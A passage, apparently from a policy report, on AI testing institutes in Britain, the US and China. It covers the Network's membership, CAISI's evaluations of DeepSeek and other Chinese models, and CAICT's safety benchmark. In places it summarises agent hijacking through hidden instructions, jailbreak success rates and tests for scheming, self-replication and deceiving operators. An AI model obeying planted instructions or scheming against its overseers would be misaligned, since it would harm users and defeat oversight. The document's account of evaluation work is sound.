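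Because of that question, the new name can be read as a retreat from risk. Britain and the United States had already dropped "Safety" from their institutes' names, and British ministers explained the Network's change mainly in terms of trust and economic growth. A risk model is what Haas called a causal belief. The Network's members increasingly agree on how to measure an AI model but have not agreed to say what would make the result dangerous, so under the agreed rules a government could accept every measurement and still deny that there was anything to worry about.

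The members may instead have narrowed their work to what all of them could defend. They had set school mathematics problems in 2024, when "Safety" was still in the name, and stated then that they were not trying to produce findings about safety. On this reading, the new name describes what they were already doing. The seismologists made progress after 1976, once they had narrowed their task in a similar way.

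The second reading fits the Network's record better. Members that want to discuss dangers do so in smaller groups. Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 together. In October 2026, Britain and Canada agreed to share information about the risks of frontier models, coordinate evaluations and explore staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). But any common account of risk that these smaller groups develop will be one shared among allies.

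### China outside the network

China attended the Seoul summit in 2024, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the summit's voluntary safety commitments. But China did not join the governments that agreed there to build the Network, and it was not a member when the Network opened six months later. Individual Chinese experts did join some of the San Francisco meetings. DigiChina found the reasons for China's absence unclear and set out three possibilities. China may have been slow to create an institute that could join. The organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners. Or Chinese officials may have held off announcing an institute for fear that nobody would invite it.

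The first explanation became much less convincing in February 2025, when CnAISDA appeared and described itself as China's representative in dialogue with such institutes. The Network still had the same ten members in July 2026.

There is a good case for admitting China to the Network. China was among the signatories at Bletchley who promised an inclusive network. Chinese companies make some of the world's most capable open-weight models, so common testing rules that Chinese testers have no part in will miss much of what people use. The Network has already tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese without a Chinese institute. Most of its joint work has involved few secrets, because it used public tests and models that anyone can download.

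The case against Chinese participation is strongest for the hacking tests, where members learn how to get the most out of an agent that attacks computers. Sharing these methods with a rival may teach it to attack. CnAISDA is also an awkward partner, since it has no clear leader and all its member institutions are under state supervision. DigiChina expected opposition to persist, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that sharpened the sense of competition. Admitting China might also lead the American member, whose commitment already looks weak, to leave the Network.

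These objections hardly apply to translation, school mathematics or rules for keeping logs. The Network could admit Chinese testers to that work and keep them out of the rest. It would then have to let them help run the models, because if they only translated, they would have little reason to trust the results or defend them in Beijing.

Britain is the member best placed to propose this because it coordinates the network and, as host, invited China to Bletchley, but there is little public record of its direct contact with Chinese institutes. In an opinion article in the *South China Morning Post*, *China-UK cooperation vital in ensuring the AI era puts people first*, Liu (2026) urged the two countries to combine their strengths. Taylor credited UK AISI with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, though this may refer more to following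 their technology than to working with their testers. UK AISI has published tests of a Chinese model with American colleagues, but none with a Chinese institute.

Pressure for closer contact has grown since Britain began preparing to chair the G20 group of large economies. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued in December that Britain could use the role to seek global guardrails against loss of control of AI, but that it would need the support of both the United States and China. The Network that Britain coordinates includes the United States but not China.

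## NIST and the American testing centre

The American member of the Network is part of NIST, an agency founded in 1901 whose main business is measurement. NIST maintains the country's standards for length, mass and time, and publishes guidance on subjects such as computer security. It cannot fine a company or order a product off the market.

NIST's lack of regulatory power made it a plausible place to test AI. A company that shows an unreleased model to a regulator may be giving it evidence against the company, so showing the model to a laboratory is less risky. NIST had also tested commercial software before. Companies had voluntarily sent it their face-recognition programs for years, and in 2019 it reported that many of the programs misidentified Asian and Black people far more often than white people.

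Foreign engineers have some reason to be cautious, however. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence agency, had planted a weakness in a NIST encryption standard. NIST later withdrew the affected part.

### Testing by agreement

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in November 2023, just after President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, and the institute has since relied on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed the first of these in August 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI had made similar arrangements by mid-2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

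Under such an agreement, a company lets the testers use a model, often before the public can. The testers evaluate it and discuss the results with the company, which decides whether to fix anything and when to release the model.

Companies may also supply versions of their models that the public never sees. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares a Chinese model with American ones, CAISI says it measured the American models' abilities with some of the companies' safeguards switched off. A filter that blocked a hacking task would have hidden how well the model could hack.

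The centre can recommend changes but cannot delay a release. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap". The centre has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the American government, while the agencies with the strongest security powers were not designed to test them.

### How the mandate changed

In May 2025 officials planned to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). An early draft of the press release listed largely the same duties as before, including work with foreign partners. In June the Commerce Department instead named the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

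A few days earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said at an awards ceremony that people wanted somewhere to find out whether a model was safe. But he added that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. Part of the mandate did continue, as CAISI would still write guidance, sign voluntary agreements and test models for security risks. But it also had to assess the AI systems of "adversaries", look for hidden back doors and foreign influence in them, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. It was to help ensure American "dominance" of international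 AI standards, whereas US AISI had helped found the Network to develop common methods.

In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan also assigned the centre to study the most capable Chinese models and publish evaluations of them.

By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre's mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is largely the 2025 text with "SI" in place of "AI". It limits the centre to leading unclassified evaluations and requires it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It does not mention loss of control, but late in 2026 the centre published advice on a closely related subject, preparing for incidents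 while training and testing models.

### The test of DeepSeek's models

CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The testers used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

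According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in hacking and software engineering. CAISI listed scores for most of these models again that December, in a report on another Chinese model:

| Benchmark | Subject | Best American score | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
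|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking | 73.5% (GPT-5) | 49.5% | 40.0% |
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 66.7% (Opus 4) | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 66.7% (Opus 4) | 42.6% | 54.8% |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 86.9% (GPT-5) | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 90.2% (Opus 4) | 85.5% | 89.0% |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 87.7% (GPT-5) | 77.7% | 82.2% |
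| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics | 91.9% (GPT-5) | 72.9% | 77.6% |
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics | 91.8% (GPT-5) | 82.3% | 86.2% |

DeepSeek V3.1 trailed the best American model on all eight benchmarks, though by barely a point on one, but it beat gpt-oss on six. Anyone can download gpt-oss and V3.1, whereas GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only through their makers' services and partners. A business that wants to run a model on its own computers would therefore learn more from the comparison with gpt-oss, while a government that wants to know which country leads needs the comparison with the best models. The climate delegates in Berlin faced the same kind of choice when they argued about how to group countries.

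CAISI also found that GPT-5-mini cost 35 per cent less on average than the best DeepSeek model to achieve similar results, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

The security tests produced larger differences. One tested hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads, as in the trap tasks of the Network's third exercise. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details. The ratio does not show how often the attacks worked, since rates of 12 and 1 per cent would give the same ratio as rates of 60 and 5 per cent.

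CAISI also made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

CAISI's remaining measure was how often the models repeated claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. It asked them 190 questions about Chinese history and politics in English and Chinese, according to the security news site iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American models.

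The December report defines a score of this kind as the average share of the party's talking points that a model's answers agree with. An answer that agreed with one of the four talking points listed for a question, for example, would score 25 per cent. Answers from the Chinese model in that report, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

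### What Chinese testers could check and accept

Chinese testers could repeat much of this work by downloading DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, running the public benchmarks and comparing the scores. They would probably accept that R1 is easy to jailbreak, because DeepSeek's researchers had already acknowledged in a *Nature* paper, two weeks before CAISI's report, that a jailbreak could get R1 to produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives.

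Outsiders cannot repeat the private benchmarks or see whether the tasks were fair. The closed American models are also hard to check from China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services. According to Asia Society, the US government used export controls in mid-2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 because adversaries might jailbreak it. A Chinese institute can therefore verify most of what CAISI found about Chinese models but little of what it found about the best American ones.

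Chinese testers could probably reproduce the political scores too, but they would interpret them differently. China's rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so an answer that CAISI marks as a failure may comply with Chinese rules. CAISI also tested for only one government's narratives. Its defenders can reply that censorship is a defect for anyone who wants accurate history, and that American law does not require models to repeat the government's line. But shared measurements could not settle this disagreement, because the two governments want models to behave differently.

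The report became an instrument of competition mainly because of its choice of subjects and the way officials presented it. Prices and download numbers are weak evidence of danger, but they matter a great deal to a country that wants to sell its models. Lutnick described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", declared that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese official who read those remarks first would have little reason to trust the hijacking figures, even though these were among the findings most useful to Chinese developers.

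### The case for testing a rival's models

Testing foreign products is still a legitimate security task. Chinese models are spreading through the American economy, often without their users' knowledge. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a joint investigation, in which they had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the developer of the coding tool Cursor about their use of Chinese models. The committees warned that a company can download a model, modify it, rename it and build it into other products, and that a model is much harder to trace and replace than a piece of equipment.

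The committees also pointed to South Korea, where an attacker broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A government that declined to test such models for fear of offending Beijing would be neglecting its own citizens. But the committees, too, mixed security with commerce, and headed their first group of recommendations "Build the American Alternative".

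The quality of CAISI's later reports is a better guide to whether it was testing or campaigning:

| Published | Model and company | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| May 2026 | V4 Pro, DeepSeek | About eight months behind the American frontier; cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks |
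| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release; harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot AI (joint test with UK AISI) | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2; well below the best American models |

Several of these findings favoured the Chinese companies. In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models cost more than a comparable American one, but seven months later it found that DeepSeek's new model usually cost less. It also tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. CAISI did not attribute that improvement to its earlier criticism, but a developer who wanted to fix the weakness could have used its report.

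The figure of eight months shows how much a headline can depend on the tests behind it. CAISI used a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Here the models are the pupils. If *θ* is a model's ability and *δ* is a task's difficulty, the chance *p* that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

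A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds at it half the time. CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task were about 14 times those of V4 Pro. On a task that V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. V4 Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

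DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4 Pro level with American models that were only about two months old. CAISI also found small gaps on public tests of science and mathematics. For example, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on GPQA, against 96 per cent for GPT-5.5. But on PortBench, CAISI's private test of software engineering, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

PortBench's secrecy keeps developers from training their models on it, but it also prevents a Chinese engineer from checking that the test is fair. CAISI tried to reassure such readers by choosing its benchmarks before it saw the results and by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores to show that it had set the model up correctly. V4 Pro also did badly on a public set of hacking challenges, scoring an estimated 32 per cent against 71 for GPT-5.5, so the secret tests cannot account for the whole gap.

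Independent tests in another country can offer a partial check. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on its own hacking tasks and in simulated networks. Agreement between British and American testers would not by itself persuade the Chinese government, but it would make it less likely that the results were fabricated.

The safeguard tests on GLM-5.2 are harder to interpret. The model refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that required building working attacks on real software flaws. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its commercial service, but tested the American models with their makers' filters switched on. The testers acknowledged that Z.ai's service might have produced different results.

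This unequal treatment is reasonable because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without Z.ai's filters, so a criminal could use the model in much the same form that CAISI tested. A Chinese evaluator could accept that reasoning and still object to a chart comparing the two sets of results, since only one set includes the effect of filters. Two cooperating institutes could publish results with and without filters for every model whose developer agreed.

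### Two directors and an executive order

In 2026 the centre lost two directors and much of its public role. In April the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run it. According to Asia Society, the White House forced him out four days later because of his connection with Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration. Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over.

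On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models. It required the security agencies, in coordination with CAISI, to develop a secret benchmark of hacking ability. A model that scored high enough would become a "covered frontier model", and the order encouraged but did not require its developer to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency had been running classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024, but the order created the first general framework for classified testing.

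Secrecy has a purpose here, because publishing the level at which the government considers a model dangerous might reveal what its own hackers can do or which attacks it fears most. Asia Society nevertheless expected companies to resist a secret test. It also noted that some people in Washington regarded even a voluntary review as the first step towards licensing, and that a process built around hacking could miss other dangers, including biological misuse and autonomous behaviour. Secrecy also creates an international problem, because other countries' institutes cannot adopt or criticise a threshold they are not allowed to see.

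### The halt to public reports

Within days of the order, the administration told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Asia Society described the halt as a pause while officials put the order into effect.

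The halt was partial. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, more than a month after it began. The centre also continued to issue guidance. Its draft advice on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks is open for comment until February 2027, according to NIST.

The evaluations published after the halt thus focused on Chinese models and used American ones for comparison. This may be innocent. Chinese open-weight models are available to everyone, so a report on them reveals no company's secrets and warns the public about software already in use. A report on an unreleased American model might reveal a company's secrets about software the public is not yet using. But an engineer in Beijing sees an American government centre publishing the weaknesses of Chinese models while its government holds back reports on American ones. In 2024, the joint reports with UK AISI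 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had given foreigners some evidence that the centre was even-handed.

Fall resigned in July after three months in the post and gave no public reason, according to *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026). In August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. CBS News reported that the White House finished its voluntary testing framework that month but had not published it by 10 September.

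The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's cyber office later declined to hand over key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Companies and security agencies may know how the process works, but outside researchers cannot judge whether it is any good.

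### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

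In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News, two former officials said that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was also its acting director. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

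Critics told the AP that the White House might politicise decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, or soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped nonpartisan technical experts would do the work. The critics' concern is reasonable. A damaging report on an American model would reach Kratsios, who has reason to dislike it because he helped draft the AI Action Plan and has spent much of his time promoting American AI. Burns's removal also showed the staff that the White House was willing to intervene directly.

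Others argued that the centre would gain prominence, and perhaps money, by moving closer to Trump. They also have a point, because the centre had struggled to influence policy from inside a measurement agency several layers below the president, and neither its agreements nor its expertise gave it any say over model releases. The Mediterranean ecologists gained influence by taking posts in their ministries. Closeness to power need not silence a testing body, since UK AISI is close to the British prime minister and still publishes research that companies may dislike.

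The difference may lie in how secure each institution's position is. The British institute has had steadier leadership and far more money, and has regularly published its work. The American centre moved closer to the White House after losing two directors in four months, and had already stopped publishing some of its work. Its staff may now have more say in which American models the government worries about, but there is little public evidence of this.

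The extra money had not arrived by November. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* puts the institute's first budget at $10 million, the same amount the AP reported. Meanwhile, the number of companies with testing agreements had grown from two to at least five, and some of their models cost billions of dollars to train. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support.

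## CAICT and China's network of institutes

China has no single counterpart to the American centre. CAICT tests AI models and advises the industry ministry, MIIT. CnAISDA, a network to which CAICT belongs, represents China in meetings with foreign institutes but runs no tests.

### A think tank under the industry ministry

CAICT answers to MIIT, which both promotes and supervises China's technology industry. CAICT's experts help draft policy and legislation, and their articles often explain the ministry's position, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes. In 2018, CAICT began testing other organisations' AI systems and published a framework for AI security. DigiChina points out that the framework predates today's AI safety community.

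CAICT also leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which had more than 500 members in 2021, most of them large companies that did not specialise in AI. In the alliance's working groups, companies, universities and think tanks discuss safety, ethics and law. One group discussed a draft AI law by Chinese legal scholars that would require safety assessments of "critical AI".

Through the alliance, CAICT can influence companies it has no power to regulate. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA groups under CAICT officials wrote recommendations and a voluntary pledge for the industry. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes built on that work. Chinese companies have reason to take an AIIA pledge seriously, since it may become the basis for a later rule.

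CAICT's policy papers cover a wide range of dangers. In November 2023 it published a paper on governing "large models", the usual Chinese term for systems such as chatbots. The paper covered sexist stereotypes, help with cyberattacks, students who let a chatbot write their essays, and loss of control. CAICT's researchers connected loss of control to how hard it is to predict what a model will be able to do after training. This is a causal belief in Haas's sense, and many Western researchers share it. The paper also recommended that countries develop testing methods together, while respecting each other's "political security".

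### What CAICT's tests measure

CAICT tests models on a platform named Fangsheng, after the earliest standard measure in Chinese history. By March 2024 it had tested more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei and Baidu. Experts told Elmgren and Guest that companies take part largely because a good score helps them sell their products.

In a June 2024 report on the platform, CAICT listed support for regulation as one of the platform's four purposes. It compared the hidden dangers of AI to a "sword of Damocles" and cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's concerns about AI "taking over" humanity. CAICT thus used a foreign scientist's warning to argue for its own testing programme. Its researchers may share Hinton's fear, but a testing body also gains work and standing when officials believe that testing is urgent.

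Fangsheng's safety component, the AI Safety Benchmark, is a joint product of CAICT and AIIA. It contains 400,000 questions in Chinese, some of which use images or video. By August 2024 CAICT had sorted them into three groups:

| Group | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Social ethics | Bias, insults and hatred, mental and physical health, public order and morality, "AI consciousness" |
| Data security | Personal privacy, company secrets |
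| "Bottom lines and red lines" | Politically sensitive content, illegal content |

In the first round, in early 2024, CAICT tested eight models with 7,343 questions on 12 subjects. Seven of the models were Chinese and the eighth was Llama 2, from the American company Meta. Each model's "responsibility score" is the share of questions that it answered accurately and appropriately. Its "safety score" also counts the questions that it refused to answer. A model that refused every question would score zero for responsibility and 100 per cent for safety. Publishing both scores shows how much of a model's safety score comes from refusals.

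The questions closest to loss of control come under "AI consciousness", which covers "anti-human inclinations" and an item that translators have rendered as both "appeals for rights" and "appeal for power". The Chinese words for "rights" and "power" sound the same, and Elmgren and Guest considered whether there was a typing error before deciding that "rights" was more likely. The difference matters because researchers who worry about loss of control worry about models that seek power. CAICT's reason for counting such answers as unsafe is also unclear. Its testers may see them as evidence of what a model is inclined to do, or may just not want a chatbot to say such things to the public. UK AISI tests whether a model can deceive its operators or copy itself, so the two bodies could mean very different things when they report on "loss of control".

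The term "red lines" could cause a similar misunderstanding. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 used it for dangers that no AI system should be allowed to pose, but in CAICT's benchmark it covers political and illegal content. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) note in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that the political questions concern territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies. The American centre marks a model down for repeating the Chinese Communist Party's claims on these subjects. CAICT presumably marks it down for contradicting them, so a model could not do well on both tests.

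### Bad results without names

CAICT has kept its benchmark going longer than some Chinese rivals. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding checked on three Chinese safety benchmarks in 2025 and found that only CAICT's had regular updates. He thought it had narrowed, because the early 2025 update covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. Ding later corrected himself in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), because he had missed a detailed set of tests on models that write code.

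CAICT published those tests in July 2025. They covered nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two of the fifteen as high risk, nine as medium, three as low, and one as "controllable".

CAICT described other unwelcome results in a report that November. With the company Ant Group, it had examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes out before it answers, and found sensitive content in 6 per cent of cases. A filter that checked only the final answers would miss this content. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output tripled when testers tried to provoke such output.

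CAICT did not name that model, and it leaves the names out of most of its published results, so they may embarrass the industry but seldom a particular company. The figures are almost useless to foreign engineers, who cannot repeat a test on an unnamed model. CAISI, by contrast, names Chinese models but now publishes little about American ones except as a comparison.

The institute also works closely with companies whose models it tests. *Chinese SafetyQA*, by Tan, Zheng and colleagues from CAICT and Alibaba, presents a benchmark of what models know about safety in law, policy and ethics. Such collaboration brings in expertise that a think tank may lack, and Western institutes also depend on companies' goodwill, but it gives outsiders another reason to want names and methods disclosed.

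For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish the results. The programme included tests of AI agents and smartphones, and a measure of how independently AI can write code. Issuing certificates would make CAICT something like a product-testing laboratory, a role UK AISI has refused.

### The companies' safety commitments

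In December 2024 AIIA released a set of AI Safety Commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. They promised to:

- set up teams responsible for safety
- test their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would
- protect data
- secure the infrastructure that their models run on
- be open about what their models can and cannot do
- support research on the safety of frontier AI

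Singer found that these promises closely resemble the ones companies made at the Seoul summit seven months earlier, sometimes in identical language. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, had signed in Seoul. Singer concluded that CAICT and AIIA had probably modeled the promises on the Seoul text. He thinks Beijing often prepares to join an international effort by first launching a Chinese version, because an idea lasts longer in Chinese politics if officials can point to Chinese roots.

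But the Chinese commitments leave out the central element of the Seoul text, its risk thresholds. In Seoul, companies agreed to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable and what they would do if a model came too close to posing them. Singer suggests that the Chinese government, which wanted to be seen encouraging AI, may have found thresholds too restrictive. Without them, a Chinese company can find in testing that a model is dangerous, release it anyway, and still keep most of its commitments. The Chinese text is stronger on data and infrastructure, and it has a line on open-source models, which Chinese companies often release.

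In March 2025, CAICT began collecting examples of how companies were carrying out the commitments. By July it had a website listing 43 common practices. The entries were fairly generic and gave little detail about any one company, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025). Concordia, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, had previously helped CAICT collect good practices, so it had no obvious reason to be harsh.

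A revised version that month added five companies and a promise to take part in international discussions. It also included a request for companies to assess the abuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", which it did not define, and dropped an earlier mention of agents and robots.

Sources disagree about DeepSeek's position. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of commitments. A reader replied on AI Frontiers' newsletter page that the "second round" was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek had already disclosed how it was meeting the first. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but Concordia AI also described the new companies as joining the original 17. Either way, the public cannot yet tell from CAICT's website whether a given company has met its commitments. AI Frontiers also called compliance with the Seoul commitments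 patchy worldwide, and said that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

### How CnAISDA came about

When Britain and the United States launched their institutes in 2023, Chinese experts had no equivalent to represent them. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs what happened next from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

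In June 2024, several Chinese speakers at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. A month later, the Communist Party's leadership endorsed a "supervision and regulation system" for AI safety, without saying which risks it meant. Several groups then competed to become the national institute. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to belong to the national one. At the United Nations in September, Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide that mentioned a Chinese research network on AI development and safety. The government made no announcement until the Paris summit of February 2025, where CnAISDA held its first event.

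CnAISDA has eight members: CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). Unlike the other members, CCID has done little on AI. It belongs to MIIT, as CAICT does, and coordinates industry groups such as the semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues thought it might provide office support, or that the government wanted someone to speak for industrial development among the many people concerned with safety.

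The network's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and its best-known supporters are also based there. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and China's only winner of the Turing Award, told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that humanity would "be eliminated" if it did nothing about AI. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and has signed international statements on extreme AI risks. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced the network in Paris and defended it in the *South China Morning Post*. All three had access to officials long before CnAISDA existed, but the network gave them a title to use when meeting foreigners.

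Elmgren and Guest had published their survey four months before the launch, to tell foreign institutes whom to approach in China. Four of the five bodies they recommended most strongly are now in CnAISDA, either directly or through Tsinghua:

| Body | What it is | Best match with a foreign institute's work | In CnAISDA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Think tank under MIIT | Testing models | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research laboratory | Technical research and testing; international cooperation | Yes |
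| BAAI | Government-backed research institute | International cooperation | Yes |
| Institute for AI International Governance | Policy institute at Tsinghua | International cooperation | Through Tsinghua |
| TC260 | Committee of the national standards body | Safety standards | No |

The Shanghai laboratory's technical work is the most like UK AISI's. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, with red lines for dangers such as biological weapons, self-replication and "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. The laboratory then used UK AISI's Inspect software to test 18 Chinese and foreign models against the framework. Unlike CAICT, it uses the term "red lines" in much the same sense as Western researchers do.

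### Why a network is not an agency

In late 2025 CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. It lacked an agency's ability to hire testers, sign agreements with companies and take responsibility for its results. If its representatives agreed with UK AISI on how to grade self-replication tests, they could not require anyone in China to use the method. They would have to persuade CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and BAAI, each of which has its own platform and patrons.

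The arrangement suits the Chinese government, which did not have to choose among competing institutions or impose new duties on companies. It may also suit the members, since a single new agency could have taken over their work. CnAISDA's choice to concentrate on diplomacy limits it more than its structure does, because a network can run tests if its members want to. Canada and France also built their institutes as networks of existing bodies, and France ran models in the Network's third testing exercise.

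Its relationship to the state became a little clearer in July 2025, when it organised a session on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's economic planning body, said the founders had acted "with the support of the government". At the same session Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in CBRN fields, a danger that the British and American institutes also take seriously.

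A year later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed meeting in Shanghai on testing, standards and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Yao presented new Tsinghua work on automated testing and named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control during long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He called for open methods and reproducible tests, a standard that CAICT's anonymous results do not meet. The meeting moved CnAISDA closer to technical matters, but its members presented separate work and the organisers announced no joint test.

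Some obstacles lie outside China. In March 2025 the American government put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade with organisations it considers a security concern. The listing does not forbid conversations about safety, but its limits are unclear enough to deter American engineers. Other governments have more freedom. Singapore has worked with BAAI on attacking models to find their weaknesses, and UK AISI has approached Chinese organisations.

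### Following one idea into official documents

Supporters of contact with these bodies hope that they carry foreign ideas about risk into Chinese policy. Loss of control makes a good test, because it appears at every stage from scientists' statements to party documents:

| Date | Who | What they wrote or said |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Advisory committee of the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan | AI should always be under human control |
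| May 2023 | Chinese and foreign researchers, including Zeng Yi | The risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority |
| November 2023 | CAICT | People could lose control of AI because its abilities are hard to predict |
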